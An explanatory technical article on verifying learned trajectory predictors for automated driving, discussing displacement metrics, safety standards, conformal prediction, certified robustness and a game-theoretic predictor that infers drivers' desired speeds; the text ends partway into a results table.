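# Verifying learned trajectory predictors for automated driving by inspecting their intermediate variables

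## Trajectory prediction, intermediate variables and verification

Trajectory prediction is the task of estimating where other road users will be over the next few seconds from how they have moved so far. An automated vehicle needs these estimates because the safety of its plan depends on what others do. For example, it may be driving in the rightmost lane of a highway while a human driver comes down the on-ramp beside it, in a lane that is about to end. If the other driver is going to pull ahead, the automated vehicle should slow down; if the other driver is going to merge behind, it should hold its speed. Its software therefore has to predict both which car will go first and how fast the merging car will travel, and a mistake about either can put both cars in the same stretch of lane. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026)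 includes a similar scenario with the roles reversed, in which the automated car is on the ramp and must infer whether an approaching car will yield or keep its speed.

The trajectory predictor makes these estimates. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, place it between localisation and perception, which supply its input, and planning and control, which use its output. At a minimum, the input is a list of positions for each road user at successive moments. Many predictors also use speed, heading and a detailed map of lanes, crossings and stop signs, according to the survey by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. The output is a list of future positions. For example, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic, samples positions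 ten times a second and has 91 time steps per scene. A predictor receives the first 11 steps, about one second of motion, and must forecast each car's position at the remaining 80, which cover eight seconds.

### Why a predictor returns several futures

The same second of past motion can lead to different futures. Suppose the two cars start level and the automated vehicle holds 23 m/s, covering 69 m in three seconds. The merging car might then be at 75 m if its driver goes first, or at 63 m if its driver yields. A predictor that must return a single answer, and is trained to keep the average error small, tends to predict a position between the two. The midpoint is 69 m, which would put the merging car level with the automated vehicle, an outcome neither driver would choose. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and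 colleagues, 2018) showed the same effect at an intersection, where a single-answer model predicted roughly the mean of going straight and turning right.

The usual remedy is to return several distinct futures, called modes, each with a probability. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as learning a distribution p(Y | X, I), the probability of the future trajectories Y given the observed motion X and context I, such as a map. The modes and their probabilities summarize that distribution.

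Cui and colleagues trained a network to output a fixed number of trajectories, or modes, with probabilities that sum to 1. For each training example, they found the trajectory closest to what the car actually did. They adjusted the network to bring only that trajectory closer to the real one, and to push its probability towards 1 and the others towards 0. Over many examples, each output specialises in one kind of behaviour, such as turning. When training goes badly, the outputs bunch around the most likely future or merge into one that no driver would follow, a failure known as mode collapse.

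At an on-ramp, each mode also has to cover both cars. Separate forecasts might give the merging car a 60% chance of pulling ahead and the highway car a 70% chance of holding its speed, without showing how likely each combination is. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) introduced the Waymo dataset in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* and argue that merges and other critical situations need joint prediction for this reason. In their format, each mode contains a trajectory for every car involved and one confidence value for the whole set.

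Which car goes first can be computed from geometry. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) draw a line from one car to the other and add up how far it turns during the encounter. The sign of the total angle identifies the mode, which here means who goes first. At a right-hand on-ramp, for example, the line from the automated vehicle to the merging car starts out pointing right. It turns anticlockwise until it points forward if the merging car goes ahead, and clockwise until it points back if the merging car falls in behind.

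### How far off a forecast is

Researchers mostly score predictors by displacement error, the straight-line distance between the forecast position and the actual one. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these distances over all future time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. Suppose the merging driver goes first, at a steady 27 m/s, and the predictor has returned two modes, with most of the probability on the wrong one. All positions and errors are in metres.

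| Time | Actual position | Mode "merging car first" (probability 0.3) | Error | Mode "merging car second" (probability 0.7) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 27 | 25 | 2 | 23 | 4 |
| 2 s | 54 | 50 | 4 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 s | 81 | 75 | 6 | 63 | 18 |
| Average | | | 4 | | 10.7 |

The first mode has an ADE of 4 m and an FDE of 6 m; the second has 10.7 m and 18 m. Researchers commonly report only the lowest errors among a predictor's modes, called minADE and minFDE, which here are 4 m and 6 m. These scores don't account for the predictor giving the better mode only a 30% chance. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) also warns that both scores become deceptively low as the number of forecasts grows, because with enough guesses one will land close.

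Some scores do take account of the probabilities. The Argoverse 2 benchmark uses one, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), that adds (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability of the mode being scored. In the example this gives 6 + 0.49 = 6.49. If the predictor had been 90% sure of the right order, the score would have been 6.01. Favouring the wrong order therefore adds about as much to the score as half a metre of position error, which seems a small penalty. Another common score, the miss rate, counts the cases in which no mode ends within some distance of the truth, often 2 m. With that threshold, both modes above are misses.

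Distance error is also a poor measure of whether a forecast gets the order of the cars right. A forecast that put the merging car at 99 m would have a final error of 18 m, the same as the yielding mode, but it would correctly predict which car goes first. Hugenholtz and colleagues make this point with an intersection example in which two forecasts have similar final errors but only one has the cars crossing in the right order.

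### Numbers with and without a name

The intermediate variables of a neural network are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Researchers often call them latent variables, or latents, because nobody observes them directly. *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space* (Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues, 2021) describes the common two-part arrangement, in which an encoder condenses the input into a short list of numbers and a decoder turns that list into the output. In an ordinary network of this kind, the list for the merging car might begin 0.31, −1.20, 0.07. Training has set these values to whatever makes the forecasts accurate. No one chose a meaning for the second entry, so an engineer has no grounds for calling −1.20 too high or too low.

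A desired speed of 27 m/s is also a latent, since the sensors measure the merging car's actual speed, not the speed its driver wants. The car may be doing 22 m/s on the ramp while its driver intends to settle at 27 m/s. But desired speed has a unit and a meaning, so people who know how cars behave can judge whether a value is plausible. For example, a desired speed of 70 m/s on a public highway suggests an error.

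A latent variable can be named for its role in the rest of the computation. Neumeier and colleagues replace the learned decoder with equations of motion. The first latent is used as the acceleration a in the formula for distance travelled, v₀t + ½at², where v₀ is the car's latest measured speed. The encoder therefore has to output a workable acceleration to produce a good forecast. The formula alone does not guarantee that this value matches what the driver is doing with the pedals.

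A network can make correct predictions for bad reasons, so it is useful to inspect its intermediate variables. Neumeier and colleagues mention a well-known image classifier for huskies and wolves that learned the wrong pattern from its training data. Similarly, if the merging car nearly always went first at the ramps in a trajectory predictor's training data, the predictor might learn only that, score well on recordings from those ramps, and fail at a ramp where merging drivers usually yield.

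### Testing, verification and validation

One requirement on the merging car is enough to show how four terms differ: *while the merging car is accelerating, its inferred desired speed is no lower than its current speed.* The rationale is that a driver who is speeding up presumably wants to go faster.

Verification means showing by any method, including testing, that a component meets a stated requirement. If the requirement is that the inferred desired speed never falls below the current speed, engineers could run the predictor on ten thousand recorded merges and count the violations. A single violation proves that the predictor breaks the requirement. Finding none shows that it meets the requirement on those merges, and is weaker evidence that it does so on similar ones.

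Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead of a sample. Engineers describe a set of inputs, for instance every past trajectory with speeds between 15 and 35 m/s and accelerations between 0.5 and 3 m/s². They then prove that the requirement holds for every input in the set, including the infinitely many that no one has recorded, but the proof does not cover inputs outside the set.

Validation means checking whether the requirement itself is right, and this one may not be. A driver might accelerate to 30 m/s for a few seconds to get clear of a lorry, then return to a preferred 27 m/s. During those seconds the driver's true desired speed is below the current speed, so a predictor that met the requirement would infer the wrong desired speed. Proving that the predictor meets the requirement would not reveal this error, because the error is in the requirement.

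Usage varies, and safety standards have their own wording. Neumeier and colleagues, for example, use "validation" to mean checking latents against rules written by experts, which is verification in the sense used here.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, call the lack of an interpretable decision process a significant barrier to formal verification and safety certification. They are right about requirements on latent variables, because nobody can say what value a variable should have without knowing what it represents. But a proof that relates inputs to outputs does not need the intermediate values to mean anything.

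### The proposal and what it depends on

*Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers* (Geiger and Straehle, 2020) is an early paper that clearly proposes verifying the inside of a predictor as well as its output. It lists three "intermediate goals" on the way to predictors fit for safety-critical use: building in well-understood principles about how agents interact, analysing soundness theoretically, and making the model's latent variables interpretable, "allowing for verification beyond just testing the final output". The paper's own predictor infers each driver's preferences, such as desired speed, and computes future trajectories by treating merging as a game between the drivers.

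Geiger and Straehle present this as a goal. The main text of their paper does not spell out what the verification would consist of, and it does not carry one out; the experiments measure prediction error and try the model on a simple driving decision. Nor does it say what would have to be true for a check on a latent to count as evidence of safety. At least four conditions seem necessary, though the division is not theirs:

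1. The variable has a stated meaning.
2. Its value is right.
3. Engineers can check a requirement on it.
4. Meeting that requirement limits the output error that matters for safety.

Without a stated meaning the project never starts. There is no sensible requirement to place on −1.20.

A check on an intermediate variable can pass and still mislead if the variable's meaning is clear but its value is wrong. Suppose the merging driver wants to reach 33 m/s, but the predictor infers a desired speed of 27 m/s while the car is accelerating through 22 m/s. The inferred value easily meets the requirement above, but the vehicle's software is using a wrong estimate of the driver's desired speed.

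A sensible requirement can also be impossible to check. "The inferred desired speed is within 1 m/s of the driver's actual desired speed" is probably closer to what engineers want than the weaker requirement above. But traffic recordings contain positions and speeds, not desired speeds, so there is nothing to compare the inferred value with. Engineers can easily compare it with the current speed, which the sensors supply, but this establishes less. A proof can also be infeasible because the network is too large or the set of inputs too wide for the available methods.

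The last condition concerns how the variable affects the forecast. In the simplest case, the merging car drives steadily at its desired speed, and an error of 2 m/s in that speed becomes a position error of 6 m after three seconds and 16 m after eight, so limiting the speed error also limits the position error. The predicted merging order, however, may not depend on desired speed at all. In the version that Geiger and Straehle tried on highway merges, separate networks estimate the probability of each order from the past trajectory, without using the inferred preferences. That predictor could infer the desired speed correctly and still assign a probability of 0.9 to the wrong car going first.

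How many of the conditions must hold depends on what the check is for. An engineer looking for faults needs only a variable with a meaning and a requirement that can fail. For example, a desired speed of 70 m/s is worth investigating whether or not the other values are accurate. Citing a passed check as evidence that the vehicle is safe requires all four conditions. A sceptic is likely to doubt the fourth, the link between the variable and the forecast, and can reasonably ask to test the forecast or the driving instead.

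## What safety standards ask and what output testing can show

Before approving an automated vehicle, a regulator has to decide what counts as evidence about its trajectory predictor. Two older standards divide the risks by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory error that corrupts a merging car's forecast position. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a predictor forecasts the wrong merging order at an unfamiliar ramp.

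*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes the two older standards as insufficient for vehicles that drive themselves and presents ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 as complements. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of a whole automated driving system. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the two older standards to AI components, whose safety depends on factors such as the choice of training data.

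A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its top claim might be that the vehicle keeps a safe distance from merging cars. A supporting claim would be that the predictor forecasts the merging order well enough, with test results as possible evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for a component with machine learning and templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail. In the merging example, one defeater would be that all the test recordings come from ramps where the merging car nearly always goes first.

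### The UN and EU rules

The newest rules also rest on safety cases. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. One of the two matching texts, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China but does not provide for mutual acceptance.

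Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote, while *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, quoted a UN official who expected January 2027. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July explained how countries could still object to the Regulation or decline to apply it, so January seems more likely for the Regulation.

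Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules require an audited safety management system and a safety case that the authorities can review, instead of prescribing fixed test procedures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the text under the 1998 agreement, lists simulation, track tests and road tests as the means of validation, followed by monitoring of vehicles in use.

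None of these accounts mentions a requirement for evidence about a network's intermediate variables. The EU, which adopted its own approval rules in 2022, came a little closer in a draft (European Commission, 2021). Under the draft, the manufacturer of an automated driving system (ADS) would document, among other items, an outline of the software architecture and the means by which "the realization of ADS logic is determined". Such an outline could show that a predictor computes a desired speed, but not that the computed value is correct.

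Future rules may rely even less on inspecting models. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a Dutch proposal, submitted for a UN meeting in October 2026, to regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes for data, development and testing. One stated advantage is that regulators would not need AI tests specific to each product.

A manufacturer can therefore include evidence about intermediate variables in its safety case, but apparently doesn't have to. Some engineers would be stricter. In *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, which describes work at the British company Five, Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) call interpretability necessary but not sufficient for safe prediction.

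### The case for outputs, and its cost in miles

There is a good argument for ignoring the predictor's intermediate variables. The vehicle's motion is what injures people, and an intermediate variable matters only through its effect on that motion. A test of the motion catches an error whatever its cause, including causes no engineer anticipated. It also works for any design, so a regulator can hold two manufacturers to the same standard even if only one has a predictor that computes a desired speed. Testers can also check a car's position against a recording, which they cannot do for a desired speed.

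The most direct output test is to drive and count the deaths. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the vehicle's rate is below r need enough miles that a vehicle with rate r would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

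e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

A commonly used fatality rate for human drivers in the United States is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives n = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. If one death occurs during testing, the same calculation gives about 435 million miles.

Robotaxi fleets could now drive this distance. The Korea Herald reported that private fleets in China and the United States had 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in less than a year. But the vehicles run software from several companies, and each company updates its own, so miles driven with an old predictor are weaker evidence about a new one.

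A record with no deaths also shows only that the death rate is probably below the human one. Estimating the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 30 years of driving by the same 8,000 cars. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) also puts the data needed to validate a vehicle by experience at billions of miles, and uses this to argue for formal verification.

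Supporters of output testing can reply that testers need not wait for deaths, because they can study near misses and simulate dangerous merges. Hawasly and colleagues agree that large-scale simulation is essential, since road testing covers too few of the rare events that matter, but they add that imperfect realism will always limit it. To address this problem, the UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible.

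Mileage provides even less evidence about the predictor alone. A vehicle that brakes for every car on a ramp may have a clean safety record even if its predictor gets the merging order wrong half the time. Engineers have to score the predictor's forecasts to find out whether it is making errors.

### One recorded future

Forecasts are difficult to score because a recording shows only one of several possible futures. Suppose the predictor gives the merging car a 30% chance of going first, and it does go first. One merge is not enough to tell whether the forecast was wrong or whether it was a good estimate and the less likely outcome happened.

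Engineers can collect all the merges for which the predictor gave the merging car about a 30% chance of going first and check whether it did in about 30% of them. A predictor that passes this check at every probability level is well calibrated. But if 30% of merging drivers at a ramp go first, a predictor that always outputs 30% is perfectly calibrated there, even though it doesn't distinguish drivers who will go first from those who won't.

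Displacement error can be calculated without probabilities. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a simulator to test whether a smaller error leads to better driving. They took eight predictors, ranging from a constant-speed rule to large neural networks, and trained the learned ones on traffic recorded in the same simulator. They connected each predictor to two planners: RVO, a simple planner that avoids predicted collisions, and DESPOT, a more sophisticated one that allows for uncertainty. Their driving score averaged safety, speed and comfort, with safety measured by how often the vehicle came within a metre of another road user.

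The average displacement error on the recordings did not correlate significantly with the driving score. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors tended to drive slightly better, but the trend was too weak to rely on. When Tran and colleagues instead measured the error while the vehicle was using each predictor to make decisions, it correlated much more strongly with driving performance.

They attribute most of the difference to what they call the dynamics gap. In a recorded merge, the highway car held its speed and the merging driver reacted. A vehicle with a different predictor might have slowed down, and the merging driver might then have gone first. The recording doesn't include that outcome, so it can't be used to test how well the predictor would have forecast it. They estimate that this gap accounts for 77% of the mismatch between recorded error and driving score with RVO, and 70%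 with DESPOT. These shares may be too high, because the new error and the driving score come from the same simulated drives, and a vehicle that drives erratically could make the surrounding traffic harder to predict.

Computation speed also affected the scores, an effect that no measure of distance from a recorded path would show. With the DESPOT planner running in real time, the constant-speed rule scored 0.753 and HiVT, a neural network that uses the map and the surrounding traffic, scored 0.616. The rule takes 1 millisecond per forecast and HiVT takes 24, so HiVT leaves the planner less time to compare options. When the simulator gave the planner thirty times as long, the rule scored 0.761 and HiVT scored 0.753.

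### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Open-loop evaluation compares an output with a recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the vehicle acts on the output, the surroundings respond, and the model computes its next output from the new situation. Most later comparisons of the two methods concern the path a planner chooses for its own vehicle, so they apply to trajectory predictors only by analogy.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for such planners. For seven of them, they compared displacement error with a closed-loop driving score and reported a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of values they print give about −0.14. A negative correlation is desirable because it means smaller errors go with better driving, but with only seven planners, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

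A different open-loop score, which checks a planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, predicted closed-loop driving much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. But the collision part alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress, and the planner with the best collision score came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, although they also say that the protocol behind these eight scores reports slow driving separately. The closed-loop score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions, so a high value is not purely evidence of safety.

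Displacement error may still be useful for comparing versions of one design. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of a single planner and found a negative correlation between displacement error and closed-loop performance, meaning that lower error went with better performance if the measure is read as an error. Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo result in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as the company scaled up one family of models, but this relationship did not hold across different families. A manufacturer could reasonably use displacement error to track its own predictor, but a regulator would learn little from using it to compare manufacturers.

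Closed-loop tests are output tests too, so these problems do not count against output testing in general. For example, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collision rates and displacement errors at every half second up to six seconds, which shows when a drive starts to go wrong. The weakness of closed-loop testing is that simulated drivers have to react as real ones would, and predicting those reactions is the predictor's own task.

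### Conformal prediction

Both kinds of test produce averages over past cases. Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw a region around each new forecast, with a stated probability that the region contains the truth. For the merging car's position after three seconds, it works as follows:

1. Collect n recorded merges that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each one, measure the distance between the forecast and actual positions. This is the merge's score.
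3. Choose the share of misses to tolerate, α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new merge, draw a circle of radius q around the forecast position.

With 99 merges and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 7 m and the predictor forecasts that a new merging car will be at 63 m, the region along the lane runs from 56 to 70 m.

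The guarantee is that the actual position falls inside the region with probability at least 1 − α, here 90%. It requires the old and new merges to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new merge's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than q. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so a poor predictor gets the same guarantee as a good one, but with a larger circle.

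The size of the circle affects which positions the planner can rule out. In the example, the automated vehicle will be at 69 m, which is inside the region. The merging car is forecast to fall in behind, but the region does not exclude the two cars being level. Using several modes has a similar effect. If the score is the distance to the nearest mode, the method draws a circle around every mode and guarantees that the car is probably inside at least one of them, but does not identify which.

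The 90% is also an average over merges. If the region always contains the car in the nine merges out of ten that are easy, and always misses it in the tenth, which involves a lorry, coverage is still exactly 90%. An engineer can calibrate separately for lorries, but only after identifying them as a separate group and collecting enough recordings. For a miss rate α of one in a million, the rule needs at least 999,999 calibration merges to give a finite circle, which is a data requirement similar to the mileage problem.

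Coverage can be lower for a whole path than at each moment along it. If three regions each contain the true position with 90% probability, all three might do so only 70% of the time. Engineers can fix this by using the largest error along the path as the score, but this usually makes the regions wider.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. It can fail at a ramp unlike those in the calibration set, or after the vehicle starts to plan with the regions. If wide circles make the vehicle brake more often, merging drivers will be responding to different behavior than in the recordings. This is another case of the dynamics gap, and it can invalidate the guarantee even if the predictor stays the same.

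### Certifying that a forecast is stable

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) contrasts conformal prediction, which covers the true future, with methods that limit how far the predictor's output can move when its input changes slightly. These limits matter because sensors make small errors. If a car's position is 3 cm off in one of two measurements taken a tenth of a second apart, its apparent speed changes by 0.3 m/s. A forecast that extended that speed would be 2.4 m off after eight seconds.

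*TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines two versions of stability for pedestrian predictors. Both consider every past trajectory whose coordinates lie within a distance r of the measured ones. Label robustness requires all the resulting forecasts to stay within a distance s of the path the person took. Pure robustness requires them to stay within s of the predictor's forecast from the unaltered input, so it can be checked without a recording of where the person went next. In the experiments, r was 3 cm, and s was an average displacement of 1 m for label robustness and 0.5 m for pure robustness.

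The method treats the predictor as a black box. It samples altered inputs, runs the predictor on each and records the resulting error. It then fits a linear formula for the error, with the smallest margin λ that covers all the samples. The largest value of a linear formula over the allowed inputs is easy to compute. If that value plus λ is below s, the answer is "yes". If the sum is above s and the method finds an input that breaks the limit, the answer is "no". Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

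The number of samples K determines how much a "yes" is worth. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1),

where T is the number of past time steps and N the number of neighbouring pedestrians. With confidence 1 − η, the error then strays outside the fitted margin for at most a fraction ε of randomly altered inputs. For eight time steps, one neighbour and both ε and η at 0.01, K is about 7,500. The samples can be expensive: one of their four predictors needed about 20 hours for 10,000, so they used fewer for it.

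The name stands for "probably approximately correct". Up to 1% of altered inputs may still break the limit, and an attacker would look for those inputs. Zhang and colleagues searched for them with a standard attack on two of the predictors and found none where the method had returned "yes". However, they measured only the best of 20 forecasts for each input. The other 19 can therefore move a long way even when the method returns "yes", and a planner using the predictor could not tell which forecast was best.

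Bahari and colleagues instead use randomized smoothing, which changes the predictor to make it easier to certify. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to the past positions, run the predictor on 100 noisy copies, and take the median of each forecast coordinate. If the total size of the input error is at most R, that median must stay between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of the noisy forecasts, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If R is 0.1 m and σ is 0.2 m, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

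This holds because an input error of that size shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by half a standard deviation. A set of inputs that had a 31% chance before the shift can have at most a 50% chance after it, so the median cannot fall below the old 31st percentile. The same reasoning gives the upper limit. R measures the combined error across all nine past positions, so if each is off by the same amount, the guarantee covers only about 3 cm per position. The formula also requires exact percentiles, but 100 samples give only estimates of them.

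The resulting bounds are wide. For the predictor EqMotion, smoothing raised the average final error only from 1.12 to 1.14 m, but the certified worst case was 2.07 m. The smoothed forecast collided with a neighbour's actual path in 10.6% of cases, but a neighbour lay inside the certified bounds in 57%. A vehicle that treated the entire bounded area as occupied would often stop unnecessarily.

Work in 2026 has extended smoothing without removing these limits. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) found that smoothing reduced errors under attack with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but left certificates to later research. *TrajRS* (2026) certifies whether a forecast stays within a chosen distance of the true path, and one version requires this of all the forecasts, not just the best. However, the certificate concerns a majority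 of noisy copies of the input, and checking it requires the true path, so engineers can use it on recordings but not during a drive.

A stable forecast can also be wrong. Bahari and colleagues point out that with enough noise, a smoothed predictor gives the same forecast for every input and has the tightest possible bounds. Similarly, if the predictor had learned only that merging cars go first, a small sensor error would hardly change the order it predicts. Conformal regions around its forecasts would also reach their stated coverage at the ramps it learned from, so neither the stability bounds nor the coverage guarantee would reveal the fault.

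## Inferring drivers' preferences and solving a game to predict trajectories

Geiger and Straehle call their predictor the trajectory game learner, or TGL. In its merging game, each driver chooses a path, and the value of that path depends partly on what the other driver does. TGL produces a forecast in four steps:

1. The preference net, a small neural network, converts the past motion of both cars into numbers describing what each driver wants, such as a desired speed.
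2. A second network uses the same past motion to select the most likely ways for the merge to unfold, defined by which car goes first and when the merging car changes lane.
3. For each of these, a solver computes a pair of paths that neither driver could improve by making a small change alone.
4. A weighting net gives each pair of paths a probability.

Each pair of paths becomes one mode of the forecast. The proposal to verify latents applies mainly to the numbers from the first step, because those have names and units.

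### The assumed preferences

A driver's utility is a score for how well the drive suits that driver, and higher is better. In TGL, the utility at each time step is a sum of penalties:

u = −k/(g + ζ) − w₁(v − v*)² − w₂a² − w₃c² − w₄s² − w₅e

The first term penalises a small gap g between two cars in the same lane, and the constant ζ prevents division by zero. The second penalises any difference between the car's speed v and the desired speed v*. The remaining terms penalise acceleration a, distance c from the lane centre, sideways speed s and any distance e driven past the end of the lane.

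TGL infers new driver-specific numbers for each merge, but it uses the same gap weight k for every driver. The model therefore has to represent a driver who tolerates small gaps as one who cares more about something else, such as speed.

The desired speed, v*, also has a narrower meaning than its name suggests. In the experiments, Geiger and Straehle applied its penalty only during about the last second of a seven-second forecast, because this worked best. Engineers writing a requirement for v* therefore need to know that it is closer to the speed a driver wants to have reached by then than to a lasting preference.

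### One function for both drivers

A simplified merge shows what the solver does. Suppose the two cars start level, each driver picks one constant speed for three seconds, and only the gap and the desired speeds matter. The merging driver wants to do 25 m/s and the highway driver 23 m/s. With invented weights, their utilities are:

merging driver: −100/(g + 1) − 3(v₁ − 25)²

highway driver: −100/(g + 1) − 3(v₂ − 23)²

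Here g is the distance between the cars after three seconds, which is 3|v₁ − v₂|. The gap term is identical for both drivers, so it is a common term. Each desired-speed term depends on one driver's choice, so it is that driver's own term. Adding the common term once and both own terms gives a potential function:

ψ = −100/(g + 1) − 3(v₁ − 25)² − 3(v₂ − 23)²

If only the merging driver changes speed, the last term stays the same, so ψ changes by exactly as much as the merging driver's utility. For example, if the merging car speeds up from 25.5 to 26 m/s while the highway car drives at 22.5 m/s, ψ and the merging driver's utility both fall by 0.95. The same holds if only the highway driver changes speed. At a peak of ψ, neither driver can gain by making a small change alone, so the peak is a local Nash equilibrium.

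Geiger and Straehle prove that this works for any number of drivers if each driver's utility is the sum of a term common to all drivers, a term that depends only on that driver's own trajectory, and a term that depends only on the other drivers' trajectories. Their potential function adds up the common term and every driver's own term over the whole forecast. Game theorists call a game with such a function a potential game. The solver can look for the local maxima of this one function instead of solving a separate problem for each driver whose answer depends on all the others.

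### One solution for each merging order

The potential function in the example has two peaks:

| | Merging car first | Merging car second |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car's speed | 25.5 m/s | 23.3 m/s |
| Highway car's speed | 22.5 m/s | 24.7 m/s |
| Gap after three seconds | 9.0 m | 4.4 m |
| Potential ψ | −11.5 | −36.5 |

Both solutions come from the same preferences. A valley separates them, because at equal speeds the gap is zero and the common term drops to −100. A solver that starts on one side and only moves uphill will not reach the solution on the other.

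Fixing the order of the cars removes the valley in the potential. With the merging car ahead, g is 3(v₁ − v₂). The common term rises more and more slowly as g grows, and the own terms fall more and more steeply away from the desired speeds, so the potential is strictly concave, meaning that between any two points its graph lies above the straight line joining them. It therefore cannot have two peaks, because there would have to be a dip between them.

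In the full model, each driver chooses a whole path, so TGL also fixes the time step at which the merging car changes lane. Otherwise, the gap term could switch on or off during the solver's search. The 35 time steps of 0.2 seconds and two possible orders give roughly 70 regions of joint action, which the second network narrows down. Geiger and Straehle prove that the potential for their merging game is strictly concave on every region, so a standard optimiser can reliably find the single best pair of paths in each.

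The best pair may lie on the edge of a region, for instance if both drivers would prefer a slightly later lane change than the region allows, and then it may not be an equilibrium. Even if it is an equilibrium, it may be only a local one. When the merging car goes second in the example, its driver's utility is −27.6. Accelerating to 27 m/s and pulling ahead would raise it to −24.8 if the highway driver didn't react. Geiger and Straehle accept local equilibria because they are easier to compute and because they seem to match the outcomes people recognise, such as one car or the other going first.

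### Training through the solver

Traffic recordings contain no desired speeds, so the preference net has to learn from errors in the forecast. This requires knowing how the solver's answer moves when a preference changes. There is no direct formula for the answer, but at a peak the slope of ψ is zero in every direction. If the preferences θ change slightly, the actions a have to change by just enough to keep the slope at zero:

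H da + J dθ = 0, so da/dθ = −H⁻¹J.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of ψ with respect to the actions, and J describes how the slope changes with the preferences. A network layer defined by an equation like this, instead of an explicit formula, is called an implicit layer.

In the example with the merging car first, H has −7.8 on its diagonal and 1.8 elsewhere, and J for the merging driver's desired speed is (6, 0), so the derivative is (0.81, 0.19). If the merging driver wants to go 1 m/s faster, the predicted speed rises by 0.81 m/s for the merging car and by 0.19 m/s for the highway car, which can slow down less and still keep its distance. So if a recorded merging car went faster than forecast, training adjusts the preference net to infer a higher desired speed from similar past motion. At the edge of a region, the derivative is often zero, so the net may learn little about preferences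 from a merge whose prediction lies there.

This procedure never compares an inferred preference with what a driver wanted, and different preferences can lead to the same path. The theorem shows that a solution inside a region is an equilibrium of the assumed game, but not that people drive that way.

The second network must be trained separately because selecting a region is a discrete choice with no derivative. Each recording shows which car went first and when it merged, which provides the training labels.

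### Tests on 48 merges

Geiger and Straehle used drone recordings from highD, an existing highway dataset, and Highway Eagle Eye (HEE), which they published themselves. They kept only merges in which two cars interacted and all others were far away, which left 25 merges from highD and 23 from HEE. They split each set into four parts and tested on each part after training on the other three.

They also tested a variant called TGL-D. Its preference net predicts how far the desired speed is from the car's latest measured speed, and a formula keeps this difference within a sensible range. They compared their models with CS-LSTM and MFP, two neural predictors without a game layer. The table gives the mean absolute error of the most likely mode, averaged over seven seconds.

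| Dataset | TGL | TGL-D | CS-LSTM | MFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
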